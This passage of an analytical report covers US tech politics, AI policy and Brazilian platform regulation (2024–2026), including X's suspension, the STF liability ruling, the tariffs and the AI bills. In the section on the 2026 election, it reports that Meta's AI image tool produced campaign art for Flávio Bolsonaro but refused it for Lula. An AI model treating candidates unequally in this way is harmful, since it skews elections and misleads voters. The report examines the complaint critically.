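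Pressure probably mattered more at Meta. Zuckerberg announced the end of fact-checking on Facebook and Instagram in January 2025, two weeks before the inauguration, and NeoFeed described him as joining Trump's dance. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's threats against him, Trump said, "Probably." Evangelista may still be right that Zuckerberg disliked moderation anyway, since Zuckerberg had complained in 2024 about the Biden administration's demands to remove posts. But that dislike doesn't explain the timing of the announcement. If Zuckerberg hoped to avoid Meta's antitrust trial, he failed, because it opened in April.

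Of the heads of these companies, Musk had the strongest ideological tie to Trump. He spent the first months of 2025 in the administration, cutting staff and spending, then quarrelled publicly with the president in June. xAI won its Pentagon contract the following month, and Michael turned to the company again in 2026 during the dispute with Anthropic. Musk's beliefs help to explain his time in government but not the contract, which xAI won when he and Trump were barely speaking.

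### Karp and Zamiska's case for serving the state

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue much more fully for working with the military. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, they start, like Silverman, with the military money behind Silicon Valley, whose firms built reconnaissance systems and ballistic missiles during the Cold War. They say its engineers later turned to advertising, shopping and photo-sharing because markets reward whatever grows fastest. Meanwhile, governments gave up on ambitious research.

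Karp and Zamiska then argue that rights and liberal institutions need power to protect them, and that much of this power will come from software in future. They say China is developing military AI with fewer scruples, so Western engineers who refuse to build weapons make their own side more likely to lose an arms race without preventing it. They also argue that engineers have a duty to help defend the state because it made their industry possible. Finally, they want a stronger national identity, because they doubt that people will make sacrifices for a country without knowing what it stands for.

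The wiki treats the book as the most detailed document of the "technonationalist ideology" of Karp, Thiel and the circle around Palantir. Technonationalism is the belief that a nation's power depends on its technology and that companies should therefore serve national ends. The label is fair, since the book argues for tying engineers' work to state power and a common national purpose. In its notes on *Gilded Rage*, Silverman's hostile account of the same people, the wiki pairs the two books.

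The book also gives reason to doubt that the tech right has a single ideology. In his manifesto, Andreessen trusts markets to direct technology, whereas Karp and Zamiska complain that markets wasted a generation of engineers on trivial products.

Karp's company sells what he says the country needs, and the preface openly presents the book as the theory behind Palantir's work. His commercial interest is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute his argument. A more serious problem is that engineers who owe a debt to their country don't obviously owe it to whoever governs. An engineer could accept everything Karp and Zamiska say about defending democracy and still refuse to help a particular government watch its own citizens.

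The book's position on autonomous weapons is closer to Anthropic's than one might expect. Karp and Zamiska want safeguards against AI acting unchecked in defence networks and power grids. The dispute of February 2026 was largely about who should set such limits. The guest in the New York Times interview thought it perfectly reasonable for the Pentagon to refuse a supplier's restrictions, but objected to it punishing Anthropic. This seems right, because the Pentagon could have just bought from another supplier. It did so, but it also forced its contractors to drop Claude from their military work.

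Amodei did something like what Doria's 2021 letter had asked of executives. The Pentagon had a complaint similar to the letter's, about the unelected power of executives, but it was in a stronger position than Brazilian voters facing Facebook because it could cancel the contract.

Either belief or profit could explain Palantir's conduct. Albergotti (2025) writes in *Is Alex Karp for real?* that interviewers keep asking Karp about the company's work for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and about his apparent change from progressive to Trump supporter. In a16z's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (March 2026), he was still speaking about Silicon Valley's obligations to national defence. Palantir also worked for the Obama and Biden administrations, as the book's doctrine of service would predict, but one would expect the same of any contractor.

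### Early access and the withdrawn models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes these events and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. A Fortune columnist had reached the same conclusion four days after the withdrawal.

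A framework isn't very voluntary if the government can take a model off the market when it is dissatisfied. With a published licensing rule, companies would at least know what they had to prove. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders couldn't check whether officials treated every company alike.

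According to another Fortune headline, a warning from Amazon led to the White House's decision. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and had no obvious reason to help Trump punish the company, so the withdrawal may not have been further revenge on Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI both complied under pressure. Officials restricted OpenAI's release even though it had been the more accommodating of the two companies in February.

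### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Other technology leaders accused them of sensationalising the risks to hold back competitors, Huang and Isaac (2026) reported in *Alguns no Vale do Silício estão questionando apelos por uma desaceleração*. Trump sided with the critics. Perfil's *Trump ataca al CEO de Anthropic* (2026) describes his attack on Amodei, and Galão (2026) reports in *Trump diz que alertas sobre IA são feitos por “traidores”* that he blamed the warnings on "traitors". On 23 September, as Amodei and Altman headed to the United Nations to ask for oversight of AI, Fortune reported that Trump had called it a "globalist scheme".

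The heads of four leading AI companies had publicly rejected the belief that America must not slow down, which was central to Trump's AI policy. This is good evidence against a shared ideology. But the quarrel didn't end personal relations. Two weeks after the "traitors" remark, Jornal Económico's *Trump janta com líder da Anthropic e afasta preocupação com descontrolo* (2026) reported that Trump had dined with Anthropic's leader and had played down worries about recent security incidents involving the companies' AI agents.

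In November, Amodei turned his appeal into a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposed a general pause but proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. He had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, when he said it was using fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. The accusation has some merit, because a rich company can pay for inspectors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and companies that help to write a law tend to write one they can accept.

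But Amodei aimed his plan at the few companies that train the most advanced models, and the waiting period would most slow whichever of them was ahead, which might well be Anthropic. Sacks's objection would also be stronger if the alternative were a free market, but in June the administration had removed Anthropic's models from sale without any such law. Companies have more reason to flatter officials who can do that at their own discretion.

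## What it means for Brazil: platforms, elections and AI law, 2024 to 2026

In 2021 Doria complained that Brazilians had no say in what Facebook, Google and Twitter did in Brazil. Three years later a Brazilian judge blocked Twitter, by then called X, in the country. The Supreme Federal Court (STF) then rewrote the rules on what platforms must remove, and the United States put tariffs on Brazilian goods partly because of such court orders.

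Research for this report found no dated column or broadcast in which Doria takes a position on any of these events, on Brazil's bills on AI and digital markets, or on platforms' role in the 2026 election. His complaint in April 2026 that liberals had no candidate was about parties. His conclusions for Brazil therefore have to be inferred from the 2021 letter, which contains a request for the companies to act before an attack, but no request for a law and no criticism of the courts.

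### Musk, Moraes and the suspension of X

Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the STF ran the electoral court during the 2022 election and led the inquiries into attacks on democratic institutions. He had ordered X, often under seal, to block accounts that supported Bolsonaro. In April 2024 Musk threatened to stop obeying the orders and accused Moraes of betraying the constitution. Moraes added Musk to an inquiry into "digital militias", networks suspected of organised attacks on democracy. In August he raised X's fines, and X closed its Brazilian office.

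That left nobody in Brazil to answer to the court for X, although Brazilian law requires foreign firms operating there to have a representative. Moraes ordered the company to name one. When it didn't, he suspended the network on 30 August, as Hendrix (2024) reported that day in *Brazilian Judge Orders the Suspension of Elon Musk's X*. Correio Braziliense's *Bloqueio do X acirra a disputa ideológica* (2024) put X's Brazilian users at an estimated 20 million.

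The simplest defence of the suspension is that X had disobeyed a court. Carlos Affonso Souza, a Brazilian law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Brazil Bans Elon Musk’s X* that a company doesn't get to decide what is constitutional in a country. He added that some users had published the names of police officers who searched people's homes, which seemed to break Twitter's own rules. *Musk’s X Banned in Brazil* (Meyer and Bustamante, 2024) describes Musk as having sided with coup supporters.

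According to Congresso em Foco's *1ª Turma do STF decide nesta segunda se mantém ou derruba suspensão*, Moraes wrote that Musk confused freedom of expression with a non-existent "freedom of aggression", and he invoked John Stuart Mill. Mill accepted punishment for someone who incites an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, but his work offers weaker support for blocking a person's account in advance.

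Crusoé's *A piada que Alexandre de Moraes contou para a Economist* makes the critics' best argument, that those blocks are prior censorship, which the Brazilian constitution forbids. It also objects to Moraes deciding alone. Blocking an account, unlike removing a post the judge has seen, also stops lawful posts its owner hasn't yet written. Sealed orders make this worse because outsiders can't check the reasons. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension on 2 September. That partly answers the complaint that he decided alone, but it doesn't let outsiders examine the earlier orders.

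Two of his measures also affected people outside the dispute. He threatened to fine anyone who used a virtual private network to access X 50,000 reais a day. He also froze the Brazilian funds of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's SpaceX, to cover X's fines, although X and SpaceX were separate companies with different shareholders. Correio Braziliense reported that the bar association and Arthur Lira, then president of the Chamber of Deputies, reacted to the freeze.

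*By banning ‘X’, Supreme Court treats Brazil as a lawless land* (2024), an editorial in Gazeta do Povo, made a weaker criticism when it grouped Brazil with North Korea, China, Iran and other countries that have banned the network. Users in Iran can't expect the ban to be lifted, but X came back in Brazil on 8 October, after it paid its fines, blocked the accounts and named a representative.

A search found no reply from Doria to these critics. The suspension did give him something that was missing in 2021, a Brazilian institution that could make a platform's owner obey. Yet he gives no test in his letter for when a judge has gone too far, and he counts speaking and publishing among the essential freedoms. A liberal who holds that view could support the suspension of X and still want Moraes to publish his orders.

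### Meta's appeal to Washington

When Zuckerberg loosened Meta's moderation on 7 January 2025, he also promised to work with Trump against governments that pursue American companies and push for more censorship. He said the only way to resist this worldwide trend was with the US government's support, according to O Jacaré's *Meta promete se aliar a Trump contra países que regulam redes sociais* (2025). He accused Europe of institutionalising censorship. Congresso em Foco reported that he also said Latin American countries had "secret courts" that could order companies to take things down quietly.

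Brazil has sealed court orders but no secret courts, so the phrase distorts a real practice. The government demanded an explanation within days. Meta answered that it was ending fact-checking only in the United States for now, according to Agência Pública's *Fact-Checking Is Dead, Long Live Fact-Checking!* (2025). But its looser rules on hateful speech did apply in Brazil.

Doria had asked Zuckerberg to give Brazil his attention. By 2025, Zuckerberg wanted Donald Trump's help against Latin American courts, so anyone who still wanted the outcome Doria had sought had to look to Brazilian law.

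### The STF's ruling on liability

The law in question is the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet statute. Under its Article 19, a platform had to pay damages for a user's post only if it ignored a court order to remove the post. Article 21 made an exception for intimate images published without consent, for which a platform was liable if it ignored a notice from the victim. One of the two cases before the STF concerned a community that insulted a schoolteacher on Orkut, Google's old social network. Google had removed the community after a court order and argued that it therefore owed her nothing.

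On 26 June 2025 the court held by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional, according to the STF's case summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*. The main change was to extend the notice rule to nearly all illegal content (Artigo 19, 2025). Artigo 19 is a free-expression group named after an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not after the Brazilian provision.

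| Content | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Most crimes and unlawful acts | It receives a notice and doesn't remove the content |
| Crimes against honour, such as defamation | It ignores a court order |
| Paid advertising and posts spread by bots | The court presumes liability unless the platform shows that it acted diligently and promptly |
| The gravest content, such as attacks on democracy, terrorism or child sexual abuse | It fails systematically to prevent or remove such content |
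| Private messages and email | It ignores a court order |

Under the old rule, a victim had to sue and wait while the post spread. Under the new one, a platform that keeps a lawful post after a complaint risks paying damages but loses almost nothing by deleting it, so companies will probably delete too much. Artigo 19 also finds the duty to avoid systemic failure uncertain and presumed liability problematic. The old rule still applies to private messages, which protects confidential conversations but leaves much of WhatsApp's political traffic as it was.

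Moraes argued in his vote that big tech companies have a political ideology while posing as neutral, and that self-regulation had failed, according to Correio Braziliense's *Moraes* (2025). The argument about self-regulation is a better basis for the ruling, because a company's politics is a poor reason to make it pay damages, and the rules in the table would apply to a platform regardless of its owner's politics.

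The National Council of Justice (CNJ) says in a 2025 booklet on press freedom that the judges decided concrete cases and set criteria that will hold until Congress chooses to legislate. This is only half convincing as an argument that they didn't write a law. The court had to decide whether Article 19 was valid, but it didn't have to design several kinds of liability to replace it. The justices unanimously settled the final wording on 17 June 2026, Itabira Online reported.

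The Senate passed Bill 2630, a general law on platforms known as the "fake news bill", in 2020, but the Chamber never voted on its final text. Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) describes how the companies' lobbyists helped defeat it. At least eleven of them had worked for industries such as oil, mining, tobacco and banking. The lobbyists pressed business confederations with little connection to technology to oppose the bill. Data centres also came up in the negotiations, which one participant, speaking anonymously, called "a very clear quid pro quo". The ruling is partly a product of that lobbying, since a court can step in more easily when the legislature hasn't passed a law.

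The ruling gives the companies a financial reason to remove dangerous content sooner, as Doria had wanted. It also leaves them to judge most complaints in the first instance, so it doesn't reduce the editorial power he objected to.

### Tariffs and the trade investigation

On 9 July 2025 Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods. In his letter to Lula, he complained of Bolsonaro's prosecution for attempting a coup and of "secret and unlawful" censorship orders to American social media companies. Six days later his trade representative opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against foreign practices it considers unfair to American business. The investigation covered digital trade and electronic payments, along with unrelated matters such as ethanol and deforestation. At the end of the month the US Treasury imposed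 sanctions on Moraes, which it lifted in December.

X submitted comments to the investigation accusing Brazil of violating the Marco Civil and international treaties and of illegally punishing American companies, including SpaceX. Araujo (2025) reproduces the comments in *Elon Musk revela a desordem brasileira ao governo americano*, a sympathetic blog post. The complaint about SpaceX has some force because of the Starlink freeze. The broader charge of discrimination is harder to sustain because the liability rules also apply to Brazilian platforms. The rules mostly affect American companies because they own most of the big networks.

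The United States was running a trade surplus with Brazil, so a deficit can't explain the tariff. The tariff largely failed as pressure. The STF convicted Bolsonaro in September and kept its liability ruling, and that same month Lula's government sent Congress a new bill on the companies' market power. But the problem was now harder than Doria had suggested in 2021, when he complained that a few executives answered to nobody in Brazil. A Brazilian court could hold them accountable, but US tariffs might then hurt Brazil's coffee and beef exporters.

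### Platforms and AI in the 2026 election

Two months before the vote, Azedo (2026) warned in *A disputa pelo poder das big techs chega com tudo às eleições* that Silicon Valley's political turn went beyond a few billionaires showing interest in the American far right. He also noted Brazil's long experience of mass messaging and doctored videos. In 2024, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) had banned deepfakes from campaigns and required labels on other AI-made material. Those rules mainly addressed the conduct of campaigns and their supporters, but in the runoff between Lula and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's eldest son, the main dispute was about Meta itself.

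On 14 October, *IA da Meta favorece campanha de Flávio Bolsonaro* (Panho, 2026) reported that Meta's AI tool produced campaign art with Flávio's name and number but refused to do so for Lula. Meta said it had corrected this, but Panho still found problems. The TSE ordered the company not to favour either candidate's posts. The Justice Ministry recommended that prosecutors and the data protection agency act over Meta's lack of transparency in moderating electoral content, according to *Governo quer processos sobre a atuação da Meta* (Strickland, Silva and Souza, 2026). *Censura y manipulación algorítmica* (El Salto, 2026), which sides with the accusers, put the number of complaints against Meta and AI services in the thousands.

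The fault in the image tool was real, and anyone could test it. It doesn't show intent, because a filter meant to block all politicians might have included a sitting president and missed a senator. It also doesn't show that Meta promoted Flávio's posts in the feed, which would matter much more to voters. Settling that would take Meta's data on how it ranked both candidates' posts. Thousands of complaints can show that many people suspected bias, but they can't establish that the feed was biased, because users can't see what it shows everyone else.

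Lula's campaign nevertheless asked the TSE on 21 October to cancel Flávio's candidacy and bar him from office for eight years over Meta's unequal treatment, according to Terra's *Lula pede ao TSE cassação e inelegibilidade de Flávio por 8 anos* (2026). Under Brazilian law, a candidate who merely benefits from a serious abuse can lose their candidacy, but the eight-year ban is for people who contributed to the abuse, so the campaign needed evidence that Flávio had done so. Removing a candidate days before a runoff because of a company's software would also have been drastic and would have punished his voters.

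Viana (2026), in *A eleição das Big Techs*, called Brazil the centre of the world in the fight against tech oligarchs, whoever won the election. Nassif (2026), in *A hora de regular as plataformas*, proposed algorithmic transparency, independent audits, and rules on political advertising and competition. Of these measures, audits would help most in the dispute over Meta, because they could either clear the company or confirm the accusations against it. Two days after the runoff, Rocha (2026), in *Especialistas analisam “intromissão” das big techs*, reported that Lula wanted more control over the platforms but that pursuing it would be complicated.

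If Meta really had taken a side, Doria's remedy of 2021, earlier and firmer action by the platform, would have made things worse.

### The AI bill and the "PL das big techs"

Bill 2338/2023, the AI bill, would regulate systems according to the harm they can do. It would ban those of "excessive risk", such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour and tools that manipulate people into harming themselves or others. High-risk systems include AI that selects job applicants or students, decides who gets public benefits, helps with medical diagnosis or assists judges. Their developers and users would have to assess the effects on people's rights, test for discrimination, keep records and provide human oversight. A person affected by a high-risk system's decision could demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. The duties for other systems would be lighter.

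The bill also requires developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on and to pay for commercial use. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil.

The Senate passed the AI bill on 10 December 2024. Shortly before the vote, after objections from the right, senators removed the algorithms that recommend posts on social networks from the high-risk list. This was the part of the bill closest to Doria's concern. Without it, a platform that used AI to choose what millions of voters saw would not have the same duties as a bank that used AI to refuse a loan, which might have to explain its decision. The Chamber set up a special committee in 2025 but did not vote on the bill that year. No official record of the bill's status in December 2026 has been found.

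The digital markets bill, 4675/2025, is about competition and has moved faster. The Chamber passed it on 3 December 2026 and it now goes to the Senate, according to *PL das big techs é uma tentativa de incluir empresas* (de Paula, 2026). The bill aims to stop companies such as Amazon, Meta, Google, Apple and the delivery app iFood from shutting out competitors. The inclusion of iFood, which is not American, weakens the claim that the bill is an attack on American firms.

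Ordinary competition law punishes an abuse after it happens, often years later. The government's original text would let Cade, the competition authority, use a new digital markets unit to designate the largest platforms in advance and give each one specific duties. Cade might, for example, bar an app store from ranking its owner's products above a rival's, or require a platform to let users take their data elsewhere. Companies with yearly revenue above 5 billion reais in Brazil or 50 billion reais worldwide would be eligible for designation.

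The bill doesn't regulate speech, so it would not have stopped the lies about voting machines that alarmed Doria. It might eventually weaken a few companies' hold on public debate.

### "False populism" and Bolsonarism

According to a reading note on Pedro Doria's wiki, the "false populism" that Silverman finds in American billionaires has "direct structural analogues" in Bolsonarism. The note doesn't elaborate.

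Much of the comparison is accurate. Bolsonaro ran as an outsider in 2018, although he had been a federal deputy for 27 years and three of his sons held elected office. Like Musk, he presented limits on himself as limits on the public's freedom, said that an establishment of judges, journalists and officials was silencing ordinary people, and used social networks to get around the press.

But Silverman's argument is about class, and the likeness is weaker there. Musk and Andreessen have capital, and Musk also has a platform, but they needed Trump to win the votes. Bolsonaro owned no platform, and he won 58 million votes himself in 2022, though he lost the election. His movement drew on evangelical churches, farmers, police and soldiers, and many of these supporters were far from rich. Calling all this false populism risks treating those voters as dupes of wealthy backers. Bolsonarism also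 had a route to power through the military that the billionaires lacked, which is why Doria wrote so much about generals in his letter.

The tariffs exposed another difference between Bolsonaro's movement and the American billionaires who back Trump. The billionaires can call themselves nationalists without asking a foreign government to punish their country. Bolsonaro's movement presented itself as patriotic, yet his son Eduardo lobbied in Washington for measures against Brazilian authorities, and exporters in farming states that had voted for Bolsonaro were among those affected by the tariffs.

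### Building instead of regulating

Some Brazilians think even strict rules would leave too much in foreign hands. Lucas Vilalta, who wrote a report on big tech's threats to democracy, told de Paula that the digital markets bill tries to bring the companies within the "rules of the game" but that regulation is not enough. Democracia Socialista, a current within the PT, argues in *Suspensão do X comprova necessidade e viabilidade de plataformas públicas não estatais* that Brazil needs public platforms outside state control. It blames the existing networks' business model, which rewards content that keeps people scrolling by making them angry. Carvalho (2025), in *Uma nova ordem global nas políticas digitais*, describes digital technology as the main infrastructure for political participation. That is a reason to take the idea of public platforms seriously, because countries don't usually leave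 such important infrastructure entirely to a few foreign owners.

Brazil has built something comparable. Pix, the instant payment system that its central bank launched in 2020, quickly became part of daily life, and it was prominent enough that the American trade investigation included government-run payment services. But Pix had an advantage that a social network wouldn't, because the central bank could require the big banks to join, whereas nobody can require people's friends to switch networks. When Moraes suspended X, more than two million people joined Bluesky, another American company, within days.

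A public network would also need someone to decide what to remove. "Non-state" control is meant to keep that decision away from the sitting president, a sensible precaution in a country that elected Bolsonaro, but the network would still need a board, a budget and a way to appoint the people who run it. A search found no text in which Doria says whether Brazil should build its own network.
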